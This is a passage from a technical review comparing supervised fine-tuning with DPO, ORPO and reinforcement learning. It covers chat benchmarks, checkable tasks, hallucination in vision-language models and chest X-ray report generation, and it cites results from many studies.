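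One test problem asks for the price of boots that cost five dollars more than two pairs of heels together, with the heels priced at $33 and $66. The pretrained model answered $200. After DPO alone, it wrote numbered steps but kept repeating the same line. After SFT on 1,000 worked solutions, it laid out the steps correctly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them. After SFT and DPO, it got the right answer, $104. This single example fits the overall result that SFT taught the form of a solution, but the best mixture was only modestly better at mathematics than SFT alone.

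### ORPO with a separate SFT stage

ORPO was meant to make a separate SFT stage unnecessary, and its original results relied on weak baselines. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) retested ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B after tuning each method's settings. One experiment used UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training, so that no method had extra data.

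SFT had a length-adjusted score of 6.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and single-stage ORPO scored 14.8. SFT followed by training on only the odds-ratio part of the ORPO loss scored 24.1. SFT followed by DPO scored 23.4, about the same given standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9 points.

Fan and colleagues left open whether their gain of about 20 points from DPO on UltraFeedback came from the comparisons or just from the new text. This experiment helps answer that question, because SFT had the same text and DPO still scored almost 17 points higher. The DPO model made two passes over the prompts, one for each stage, while the SFT model made one. But a second pass of SFT would probably not have closed the gap, because single-stage ORPO, which includes the whole SFT loss and did best after two passes, still scored well below DPO.

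Gorbatovski and colleagues also added a strength parameter β to the odds-ratio loss, which works much as it does in DPO. Tuning it raised ORPO's score by 3.46 points in a second set-up, where SFT used UltraChat (about 208,000 conversations). The separate SFT stage added 9.3 points on its own, though their abstract can be read as crediting the 3.46-point gain to both changes together. In the same set-up, eight preference methods scored between 20.8 and 28.3 per cent, compared with 10.3 for SFT. Methods that compare the two completions directly, such as DPO and ORPO, did better than those that score each one separately. With a 3-billion-parameter model, all eight scored within about a point of each other.

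The preference methods needed some SFT, but not much. None matched its best result when it started from the pretrained model, yet SFT on a tenth of UltraChat (about 21,000 conversations) was nearly as good as SFT on all of it. This looks like the finding in *Balancing the Budget*, although a tenth in that study was 1,000 worked solutions.

Keeping the SFT term in the loss after a separate SFT stage cut ORPO's score from 24.1 to 13.4. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which an SFT term improved DPO, though the weight on the term may explain part of the difference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested DPO on Llama-3-8B with an SFT term weighted at only 0.03. The length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 24.3 to 26.1 per cent, while the unadjusted score stayed at 21.9. In chat, the term helped little at a low weight and did considerable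 harm at a high one. But in school mathematics, where the chosen solutions were correct, it added 11 points to DPO.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Preference training has added much less where a program can check the answer. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. All the methods used the same 283,000 labelled examples. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen completion and the wrong label was the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.87 per cent with SFT, 89.46 with DPO alone and 90.05 with SFT followed by DPO. Adding DPO to SFT therefore gave about 73 more correct answers on 40,430 question pairs, with each method run only once.

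The mathematics explains why the methods came out so close. Feng and Yang's version of the DPO loss has no reference model:

loss = −log σ(β × (log P(right) − log P(wrong)))

With only two labels, P(wrong) is 1 − P(right). The logistic function σ turns the log odds of a label into its probability, so when β is 1 the loss is −log P(right), which is the SFT loss. Feng and Yang set β to 0.2, which changes how strongly each example counts but not which label it favours. The rejected completion adds no information here, because the right label determines the wrong one. Feng and Yang also tried continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, where the rejected completion does add information, but with only 131 training poems the gains were again small.

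*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to solve logic problems in a form that an automated solver can check. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO versions both solved 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the SFT version solved another 8. The DPO models were more reliable, and at 27 billion parameters DPO raised the share of answers verified as correct by 4.6 percentage points. The choice of SFT examples made a bigger difference than DPO did. On five hard benchmarks, one alternative set of examples lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's four scores by 0.06 to 0.38, while DPO changed none of them by more than 0.03.

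### Chat and expert judgement

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, propose COALA, a low-compute method that freezes the language model and trains a small network on top of it. As baselines, they ran SFT, DPO and ORPO on several models with the same datasets, and averaged three runs for each setting.

They write that SFT alone often improves a model considerably, and that DPO often does not surpass a large SFT model unless it starts from one. However, all the preference-trained models whose scores they present started from SFT, so those scores cannot test the second claim. With that start, DPO scored much higher than SFT on AlpacaEval 2.0. Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback scored 7.4 per cent after SFT and 18.9 per cent after DPO. The methods did not use equal amounts of computation. On another dataset, DPO used 3.6 times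 as much as SFT, and ORPO used even more than DPO, although Hong and colleagues had found ORPO to be faster than DPO.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the right method for a preference pair depends on how closely its two completions are rated. The paper's method, MixDPO, sorts the UltraFeedback pairs by the difference in rating. It uses DPO on the pairs with a clear winner, then SFT on the chosen completions of the 7,387 closest pairs. Starting from the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B, DPO on all pairs scored 9.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjustment for length, and MixDPO scored 14.4. With about half of the pairs moved to SFT, the score fell to 3.8, almost exactly the starting model's score. Plain DPO did better than MixDPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

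*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in using human experts as judges. Scholars spent about a year writing and revising answers to questions on Islamic ethics, law and theology. The researchers added about 2,800 of these answers to the SFT data of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. In blind comparisons, the senior scholars preferred the new model 51.3 per cent of the time and the old one 14.4 per cent. The researchers then added 5,386 preference pairs to the DPO stage. The scholars preferred the resulting model 28.0 per cent of the time and the one without the pairs 20.9 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

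Experts wrote the chosen answer in 91 per cent of the pairs. The model had probably seen most of these answers during SFT, so the pairs mainly added the rejected answers and seem to have helped little. But both models also went through DPO on about 190,000 general pairs, so the experiment does not include a model without preference training. The scholars also hardly agreed about individual answers in this last comparison. Their agreement score was 0.036, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

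The largest differences are in safety, but that comparison is the least equal. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, applied four preference methods to the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests not used in training, the SFT model wrongly answered 58 per cent of requests and the DPO model 11 to 13 per cent. However, only the preference methods had trained on safety data, so the SFT model had no chance to learn these refusals.

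The comparison between DPO and ORPO is fairer, since both had the same data and starting point. ORPO answered 39 to 42 per cent of the harmful requests, and Janiak and colleagues suspect that the SFT term in its loss caused this. They also sampled 16 answers from the SFT model and used a reward model to pick the best, which can't help much if the SFT model rarely produces refusals. The chosen answers still complied with 45 to 54 per cent of the requests.

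### The results side by side

The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores below cannot be compared between rows because the judges and settings differ. Scores are adjusted for length unless marked as raw.

| Study | Model | Held equal | SFT | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Number of examples or annotation cost | Best below about 1,000 examples | Best above that, after some SFT |
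| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Training data (UltraFeedback) | AlpacaEval 6.7% | AlpacaEval 23.4% (DPO) |
| Feng and Yang | GPT-2 (124M) | Labelled examples | Accuracy 89.87% | Accuracy 90.05% |
| *Sequent-Prover* | 27B model | Test problems | 0 problems that only SFT solved | 7 problems that only DPO solved |
| Feng and Pilanci | Llama-3.1-8B | Dataset (UltraFeedback) | AlpacaEval 7.4%, MT-Bench 5.0 | AlpacaEval 18.9%, MT-Bench 3.9 (DPO) |
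| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Starting model; DPO adds 7,000 pairs | AlpacaEval 3.7%, raw 10.2% | AlpacaEval 2.9%, raw 12.2% (DPO) |
| Sencar and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | All other training data | Preferred 20.9% of the time | Preferred 28.0% of the time |
| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Starting model only | Answered 58% of harmful requests | Answered 11–13% (DPO) |

### Patterns by task and amount of data

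The most consistent finding is that preference training works better after some SFT. The exception is the binary classification task, where the two losses are nearly the same. A small amount of SFT can be enough, and more demonstrations of the same kind add little after that.

The threshold of about 1,000 examples comes from models trained for a single task. In general chat, it may take more pairs before preference training is worthwhile. DPO on the 7,000 pairs of the Argilla dataset did not improve Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted score, while DPO on the 61,000 pairs of UltraFeedback raised it from 3.7 to 9.4 per cent. Feng and Pilanci found a similar pattern on Arena-Hard with a 3-billion-parameter model. Training with DPO on HelpSteer, which has 7,700 pairs, raised the score from 56 to 60 per cent, while training on UltraFeedback raised it from 26 to 58. But these two datasets differ in more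 than size, since people rated the answers in HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback.

The gap between the methods also depends on the task. It nearly disappears for tasks with fixed labels and is small for logic and school mathematics, where preference training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. It is widest for chat and summaries. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4o chose the SFT model's summaries over the reference ones 36 per cent of the time, compared with between 87 and 93 per cent for all eight preference methods.

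The Islamic ethics experiment does not fit this division, since its answers were long and open-ended but most of the gain came from the demonstrations. This is probably because the experts picked questions that at least one existing model had failed and wrote answers that the models had not given. In chat datasets, the chosen completions are often close to what the model can already write, so the model has more to gain from learning which of its usual responses to avoid than from imitating those completions.

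### Length, style and the automatic judge

Most of the large gaps come from tests judged by a language model, and such judges tend to favour long answers. Some of the gains disappear when the scores are adjusted for length. On the Argilla pairs, DPO raised the raw score from 10.2 to 12.2 per cent but lowered the length-adjusted score from 3.7 to 2.9 per cent. Janiak and colleagues found that DPO's answers were less concise than the SFT model's. They also report that AlpacaFarm's PPO model strongly tended to write long answers, which may have contributed to its good results.

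Length cannot explain the whole gap. On UltraFeedback, Feng and Pilanci's DPO version of Llama-3.1-8B gave shorter answers than the SFT version (average length 503 versus 546) but still scored more than twice as high. *Balancing the Budget* used programs to check the instruction-following and mathematics answers, so a judge's tastes could not affect those results, and it found the same pattern across different amounts of data.

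Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. GPT-4 rated the completions in UltraFeedback, and in many of these studies a GPT-4 model also judged the results. A model trained on the pairs may therefore be learning what its judge prefers, and adjusting for length does not correct for this. The overlap is not a problem for testing whether SFT learns a preference as well as DPO does, because the data express GPT-4's preference and GPT-4 is the right judge of it. DPO clearly learned it better, but whether people would notice the improvement is a separate question.

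The automatic judges do not agree with one another. Feng and Pilanci compared DPO with SFT using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 in all nine cases, but SFT tied or beat it on MT-Bench in six of them, though each MT-Bench score was based on only about twenty questions. Agreement with people also depends on the criterion being judged. Janiak and colleagues' judge matched human annotators on 98 per cent of safety verdicts but only 63 per cent of conciseness verdicts, where random guessing would match about half.

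DPO's lead over SFT was smaller in human votes than in automatic scores. Feng and Pilanci showed 107 people answers from four methods. On their tutoring dataset, DPO's answers received 28.8 per cent of the votes and SFT's received 16.6 per cent, a ratio of less than two to one. In the automatic scores from AlpacaEval 2.0, the ratio was nearly four to one for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same dataset.

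## Vision-language models: when the text must match an image

DPO's lead over SFT in chat may partly reflect the preferences of automatic judges. Image descriptions allow a stricter test, because a statement about a picture can be false even if it is well written. A vision-language model (VLM) hallucinates if it mentions a fork when the picture shows only a knife and a plate. A program can catch this by comparing the text with a list of the objects in the picture.

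### How a model takes in an image

Current VLMs usually have three parts, as *RI-Prune* (2026) describes. An image encoder turns the image into a series of vectors. An adapter, often a two-layer network, converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors as extra tokens in the prompt, so the probability of each token in its answer depends on both the image and the earlier text.

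Developers typically start with a separately pretrained image encoder and language model, train an adapter to connect them, and then train the whole system on images with text. SFT makes up most of this later training. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a model that was trained with SFT on 16.81 billion tokens and then with reinforcement learning on 6 million. Its SFT loss is averaged over all the answer tokens in a batch, so a word like "the" has the same weight as a word that names an object in the image, such as "plate".

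### Why the text can be predicted without looking

Suppose a description has 100 tokens, and five of them name details that only the image can settle. The other 95 follow easily from the earlier text, and every model gives them a probability of 0.6. One model looks at the image and gives each correct detail a probability of 0.9. Another guesses from the text and gives each a probability of 0.2:

| | Looks at the image | Guesses from the text |
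|---|---|---|
| Loss on the 95 ordinary tokens | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Loss on the five details | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Average loss per token | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Chance of writing all five details correctly | 59% | 0.03% |

The guessing model almost never writes a true description, yet its loss is only 15 per cent higher. It could lower its loss by the same amount without using the image, by raising the probability of the ordinary tokens from 0.60 to 0.65.

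SFT still pushes the guessing model to use the image. The upward push on a target token's score is one minus the token's probability, which is 0.8 for each detail and 0.4 for each ordinary token. But the five details contribute only 4 in total, while the ordinary tokens contribute 38.

*Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language* (2021) tested how much LXMERT, an early model that fills in hidden words in captions, relies on the image by taking the image away. For punctuation and common function words, the model's top five guesses included the correct one 96 per cent of the time without the image. In one caption, the model gave the word "motorcycle" a probability of 0.02 without the image and 0.78 with it (losses of 3.96 and 0.25).

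Models that predict the next token show a similar pattern. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that many tokens in captions by the open model LLaVA had nearly the same probability with and without the image, particularly after the first few words of a sentence. *CRoPS* (2026) reports that the image's influence drops sharply as the answer gets longer.

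Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, found that about 95 per cent of hallucinated objects in LLaVA's descriptions lay within three tokens of a token that barely depended on the image. But most tokens barely depend on the image, so nearly any word would be that close to one. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Not All Tokens See Equally*. For each token, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the image. In captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the divergence was lower on average for hallucinated words than for truthful ones, which suggests that the false words came mainly from learned language patterns.

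VLMs can still rely on the image. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's direct access to the image while it was answering, and its accuracy fell if it had not yet stated the relevant attribute. When they replaced the stored image information with information about different content, the answers shifted towards that content.

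### Reweighting the SFT loss

If many easy tokens outweigh a few important ones in training, a developer could give the important ones more weight. Shen and colleagues tried this without rejected completions. They took each target token's probability given the clean image, subtracted its probability given a heavily distorted one, and divided the result by the larger of the two probabilities. A token whose probability falls from 0.8 with the clean image to 0.2 with the distorted one scores 0.75. A negative score means the clean image made the token less likely.

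Researchers fine-tuned several VLMs in five combinations of model and dataset, and measured the share of descriptions that mentioned at least one object not in the image, a metric called CHAIR. Giving more weight to tokens with negative scores lowered this share in all five cases, by 3 to 8 points. The largest drop was for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 57.0 to 48.8 per cent. Giving more weight to tokens with positive scores, which seems the more natural remedy, lowered the share in three cases and raised it in two.

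The tokens with negative scores were more often words other than object names. In four of the five cases, the models trained this way also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were in the image. Some of the improvement may therefore come from naming fewer objects rather than from using the image better. Even so, next-token prediction produced fewer hallucinations once the developers changed which tokens they weighted most.

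### Preference pairs that differ in truth

In an ordinary preference pair, both completions may describe the image wrongly. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* that a model may learn little about the image from such a pair. One solution is to have people correct the false parts of a model's answer, then use the corrected version as the chosen completion and the original as the rejected one. This works well, but human corrections are expensive.

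Zhou and colleagues instead started from correct answers and added errors. They took 17,000 answers from LLaVA's SFT data as the chosen completions and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, corrupt them to produce the rejected ones. GPT-4V added objects that often appear with those in the image, changed how objects were related, or altered attributes such as colour. For a photograph of two men in a small boat with a television, the rejected description added fishing poles.

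After DPO on these pairs, a further training stage used distorted images to elicit the model's own errors. With moderate noise added to a picture of a knife and a plate, the model's most likely continuation of "there are a knife and" changed from "plate" to "fork". With too much noise, it became "pixel". At each position in the correct answer, the training program took the model's most likely next token given the noisy image, and these tokens formed an extra rejected completion. Because the program generated these tokens from the current model throughout training, the penalty changed as the model did, much as in on-policy training.

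The full method is called POVID. Zhou and colleagues compared it with DPO on three existing datasets, always starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B. POPE, the other test in the table, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present:

| Preference pairs | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | POPE score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 85.9 |
| Answers ranked by AI | 56.3 | 83.7 |
| Answers ranked by people | 54.0 | 81.5 |
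| Answers corrected by people | 44.6 | 86.2 |
| POVID, injected errors only | 39.6 | 86.0 |
| POVID, distorted images only | 50.4 | 85.2 |
| POVID, both | 31.8 | 86.9 |

Training on ranked answers reduced hallucination in descriptions but made yes-or-no answers worse. Training on human corrections and injected errors reduced hallucination more, without lowering POPE scores. The datasets also differ in size and other ways, but the results fit the argument that the two completions in each pair should differ in accuracy.

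Zhou and colleagues did not run SFT on the chosen answers as a control. However, LLaVA had already learned from the dataset that supplied those answers, so new demonstrations are unlikely to explain the gain. The size of the gain is less certain, because *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) quotes results from other evaluations in which POVID lowered the share of descriptions that mention an object not in the image only from 53.6 to 48.1 per cent. POVID also did not improve the score on MMHalBench, a set of questions about images with answers rated by GPT-4.

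Newer work also checks the chosen completions. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), if AI judges do not accept a chosen answer, a VLM rewrites it using the image and the judges' reasons. This guards against errors in the description that is supposed to be true. The rejected answer in the pair stays the same.

Penalising particular sentences can also increase hallucination. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) used a form of DPO on separately labelled passages and warned that lowering the probability of some sentences can make descriptions longer. The model may then run out of accurate things to write and start inventing details.

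### How DPO can ignore the image

A model may be able to distinguish a true completion from a false one by wording alone. If rejected descriptions often mention fishing poles, the model can reduce the DPO loss by becoming less likely to mention them in any description, regardless of whether the photograph contains one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the images mattered by training Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without any. The two models scored similarly on MMHalBench, and the one trained without images did slightly better. The pairs came from a dataset built from the answers of 12 VLMs, so differences in style between those models may have helped Bunny identify the preferred answers.

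Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which the text stays the same and the image changes:

image loss = −log σ(β × (change with right image − change with wrong image))

As in DPO, each "change" is measured from the reference model, here for the chosen completion only. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model learns a preference from wording alone. It raises the chosen completion by 10 nats and lowers the rejected one by 10 nats, whatever the image shows. A model that uses the image might instead raise the chosen completion by 10 nats with the right image and lower it by 10 nats with the wrong one:

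| What the model uses | DPO loss | Image loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wording alone | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Wording and image | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The wording is identical on both sides of the image loss, so its effect cancels and it cannot reduce that loss. The ordinary DPO loss is the same in both trained cases, so a developer who watched only that loss could not tell whether the model was using the image.

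For the wrong image, Wang and colleagues used a random crop of less than 20 per cent of the original. To prevent likelihood displacement, which they had also observed, they added an "anchor" that penalises the model if the chosen completion falls below its reference probability. The results were:

| Model and training | MMHalBench (0–6) | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | Real objects mentioned (%) |
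|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, before | 2.11 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
| Bunny 3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 74.1 |
| Bunny 3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 2.19 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 52.4 |

Bunny became less likely to invent objects but also mentioned fewer real ones. LLaVA improved without mentioning fewer real objects. Experts who compared Bunny's answers preferred the DPO version in 11 per cent of cases and otherwise preferred mDPO or found the two equally good. The biggest gain was on questions with a false premise, such as asking about an object that is not in the picture. Bunny's score on these rose from 0.83 to 1.50 with DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO.

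The image comparison contributed more than the anchor. When trained with both, Bunny mentioned objects absent from the image in 27.0 per cent of its descriptions, compared with 34.3 per cent without the anchor and 40.3 per cent without the image comparison. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated image instead of a crop as the wrong image, the share was 40.7 per cent, probably because the model could reject an unrelated image without examining the details.

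Crops may allow another shortcut, in which the model learns to recognise a crop and lowers the probability of any full description paired with it, true or false. One way to prevent this would be to train on both correct matches between two similar photographs and two descriptions, each true of only one photograph. The model then could not identify the correct match from the style of the text or the look of the image alone.

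### SFT on accurate captions as a control

These experiments show that preference pairs can reduce hallucination, but not whether accurate demonstrations would have done the same. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) included a control for this in *ViCrit*. They took human-written captions averaging 196 words and had GPT-4 change one phrase in each, for example by replacing "eight individuals" with "seven individuals". They then used GRPO to train a VLM to find the wrong phrase, given the image and the altered caption. Finding the phrase earned 90 per cent of the reward, and following the required format earned 10 per cent.

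For the control, they ran ordinary SFT on about 900,000 of the original captions. The last column below is the average of eight general tests, including visual mathematics and chart reading:

| Model | Training | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 28.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SFT on captions | 25.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO on altered captions | 25.2 | 53.0 |
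| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 26.4 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SFT on captions | 21.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GRPO on altered captions | 21.0 | 63.2 |

SFT reduced hallucination almost as much as reinforcement learning did, with a difference of two or three descriptions on 500 test images. SFT did slightly better at both sizes when measured by the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image. SFT used no false captions, so this improvement did not require penalizing them.

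Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage on the general tests, where SFT made the smaller model worse. But SFT taught models to write captions, while reinforcement learning taught them to check captions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the form of training. Learning to check captions also didn't improve every kind of perception. On a separate test of finding errors in captions, the larger model's accuracy on text within images fell from 54 to 25 per cent after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this drop to an imbalance in the training data.

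### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning compared

Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, compared SFT and DPO on the same 20,000 images and questions. Both methods started from the same VLM and used the same chosen completions, while DPO also used the rejected ones. They repeated the comparison with language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and several sizes of image encoder. In a further experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with either SFT or GRPO:

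| Language model or VLM | Test | SFT | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Average of 16 benchmarks | 62.3 | 63.9 (DPO) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Charts and text in images | 62.7 | 66.0 (DPO) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Visual detail and space | 59.7 | 61.9 (DPO) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Knowledge | 55.2 | 55.3 (DPO) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HallusionBench, answer accuracy | 40.8 | 48.8 (DPO) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | POPE, F1 score | 86.5 | 86.6 (DPO) |
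| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average of 16 benchmarks | 62.8 | 65.9 (GRPO) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Visual detail and space | 58.0 | 61.4 (GRPO) |

DPO's advantage over SFT was largest where the answer depended on the image. DPO also did better on NaturalBench, which pairs questions with images so that a model cannot succeed by relying on language patterns alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter version answered every question correctly in 25.1 per cent of groups after DPO and 16.5 per cent after SFT. So DPO does not always lead a model to ignore the image, and Bunny's result probably depends on its particular preference pairs.

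Song and colleagues also tested the image encoders alone. A simple classifier that used the encoder's output recognised 50.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures after DPO and 48.5 per cent after SFT. They suggest that the contrast between completions gives the encoder a more precise signal. One reason is that when a true and a false description share their opening words, DPO's upward and downward pushes on those words cancel, so the first remaining push is at the word where the descriptions differ, whereas SFT pushes on every word. In the cases that Song and colleagues visualised, DPO's gradients were concentrated on the part of the image that the question was about, while SFT's were more scattered. When the request was to describe the whole picture, the two methods' gradients looked alike.

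Better vision cannot explain all of DPO's lead, though. On MMLU, which contains no images, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 46.8 per cent after DPO and 34.7 after SFT, a larger gap than on any visual test in the table. SFT may have disturbed the model's existing abilities more than DPO did. In another experiment, Song and colleagues made 80 per cent of the training examples either much longer than those the model knew or different in format. The average score after SFT fell from 62.2 to 53.2 per cent, while the score after DPO remained stable.

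DPO's lead also depends on the data. Song and colleagues worried that their dataset, which was designed for preference training, favoured DPO. When they kept only examples with chosen completions under 30 words, DPO's average lead shrank from 1.9 to 0.8 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter language model and from 1.7 to 0.5 with the 3-billion one. More pairs did not always help. With the other settings unchanged, DPO's average score was 61.4 per cent with 60,000 examples but 54.7 with 150,000, below SFT's score with 20,000.

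Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with easy tokens, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Ye and colleagues instead gave more credit to tokens whose predictions depend on the image, while keeping the total for each answer the same. On seven visual reasoning benchmarks, their Qwen2.5-VL models did better on average than those trained with GRPO and several of its variants, so emphasizing certain tokens helped reinforcement learning as well as SFT.

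### The missing measurement

No published experiment seems to track the log-probability of rejected completions during SFT of a VLM. The comparisons above measure only models' answers after training, so they cannot show whether SFT makes false descriptions more likely along with true ones. It probably does at first if the true and false descriptions differ by only one phrase, as in the pneumothorax example.

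A useful experiment would measure how likely the model is to produce the word that makes a description false, across more than one image. For example, the model could be given a photograph of a knife and a plate, then one of the same scene with a fork in place of the plate. If SFT makes "fork" less likely for the first photograph and more likely for the second, the model has learned to use the image. If "fork" becomes less likely for both, the model has only learned to avoid the word, even though its margin on the first photograph has improved.

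## Experiments on chest X-ray reports

A chest X-ray report describes an image, and a false sentence in it can harm a patient. Radiologists have already written hundreds of thousands of these reports, so developers have plenty of demonstrations, but paying radiologists to compare machine-written reports is expensive. Most X-ray models have therefore relied on SFT alone. Since 2024, several groups have added preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, and nearly all have used programs to compare the reports.

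Most of these experiments use MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations at a hospital in Boston. A report usually has a "findings" section, which describes the image, and an "impression", which gives the likely diagnosis. Researchers grade a model's report by comparing it with the radiologist's report on the same image:

| Score | How it compares the two reports |
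|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | A program looks for 14 labels in each report, such as pneumothorax or fracture, and measures how well they match. The macro average counts every label equally, while common labels dominate the micro average. |
| RadGraph-F1 | Measures the overlap in the findings and body parts that the reports name, and in how they relate them. |
| RadCliQ | Combines several scores to approximate radiologists' opinions. Lower is better. |
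| GREEN | A language model identifies matching findings and clinically significant errors. |
| BERTScore | Measures general similarity of wording and meaning, with no medical knowledge. |

The SFT loss can be a poor guide to these scores, as Lu, Hong and colleagues noticed early on in *Effectively Fine-tune to Improve Large Multimodal Models for Radiology Report Generation* (2023). They connected an image encoder to OpenLLaMA-7B and fine-tuned the system on MIMIC-CXR. Its loss on held-out reports was much lower than that of BioVIL-T, an older system with a far smaller language model, but its CheXbert score was only slightly higher (32.0 against 31.4). It also put less attention weight on the image than two smaller GPT-2 models did. Lu and colleagues suspect that a large language model predicts the next word so well from the earlier text that minimizing the loss hardly trains it to use the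 image.

### Invented references to earlier exams

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with the patient's older ones, so they write that an opacity is larger than before or that the heart is unchanged. A model that sees only the new image learns to write such sentences anyway, which is a pure example of the knowledge-gap problem. The invented comparisons can mislead readers and crowd out useful information. A reader who learns that the heart's size is "unchanged" still doesn't know whether the heart is enlarged.

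One remedy is to filter the SFT data. Lu and colleagues dropped every report that explicitly named an earlier exam for comparison, which removed about half of the dataset. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead used such reports as rejected completions.

They first trained a VLM on MIMIC-CXR by next-token prediction. They then selected about 20,000 training reports containing the letters "compar" and had GPT-4 edit them line by line. GPT-4 kept lines that made no comparison, rewrote lines that mixed a comparison with a current finding, and deleted lines that made no sense without the earlier exam. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". This gave 19,806 usable studies, each with the rewritten report as the chosen completion and the original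 as the rejected one.

The two reports in a pair share many lines, and Banerjee and colleagues worried that ordinary DPO would penalise the harmless lines in the rejected report. They also tried versions that multiply the log-probability of unchanged lines by a factor γ. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the unchanged lines. As a control, they ran SFT on the rewritten reports with the same number of updates and learning rate.

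To count references to earlier exams, they searched each report for 43 word fragments, such as "unchanged" and "previous". A radiologist or radiology resident also read each model's reports on 33 studies, without knowing which model wrote which, and looked for errors likely to affect the patient's treatment:

| Training | Lines with a reference, per report | Reports with a reference (%) | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Major errors, expert reading (% of reports) |
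|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 51.6 | 1.39 | 64 |
| SFT on rewrites | 1.28 | 56.0 | 1.01 | 61 |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4 | 1.34 | 64 |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9 | 1.42 | 85 |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2 | 1.36 | 70 |

DPO cut the references by a factor of three to five, while SFT barely changed them. The experts found 0.30 to 0.52 lines with references per report for the DPO models, compared with 0.97 for both the starting model and the SFT model. SFT improved clinical accuracy, as measured by RadCliQ, far more than DPO, which left it about the same.

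DPO with a γ of 0.5 removed the most references and also had the most major errors, in 28 of its 33 reports compared with 21 for the starting model. One would expect its results to fall between those for 0 and 1, so this may be chance, as each version was run only once. The similar results for 0 and 1 suggest that the shared lines caused little trouble. DPO's upward and downward pushes on those lines cancel, at least before the first edited line, as they do for image descriptions with the same opening.

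### Was the DPO loss necessary?

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot suppress the invented references, and that the DPO loss is necessary. But GPT-4 left many references to earlier exams in the training reports it rewrote. By the paper's own keyword count, the original reports had 58,512 lines that referred to an earlier exam (2.95 per study), and the rewritten ones still had 23,169 (1.17 per study).

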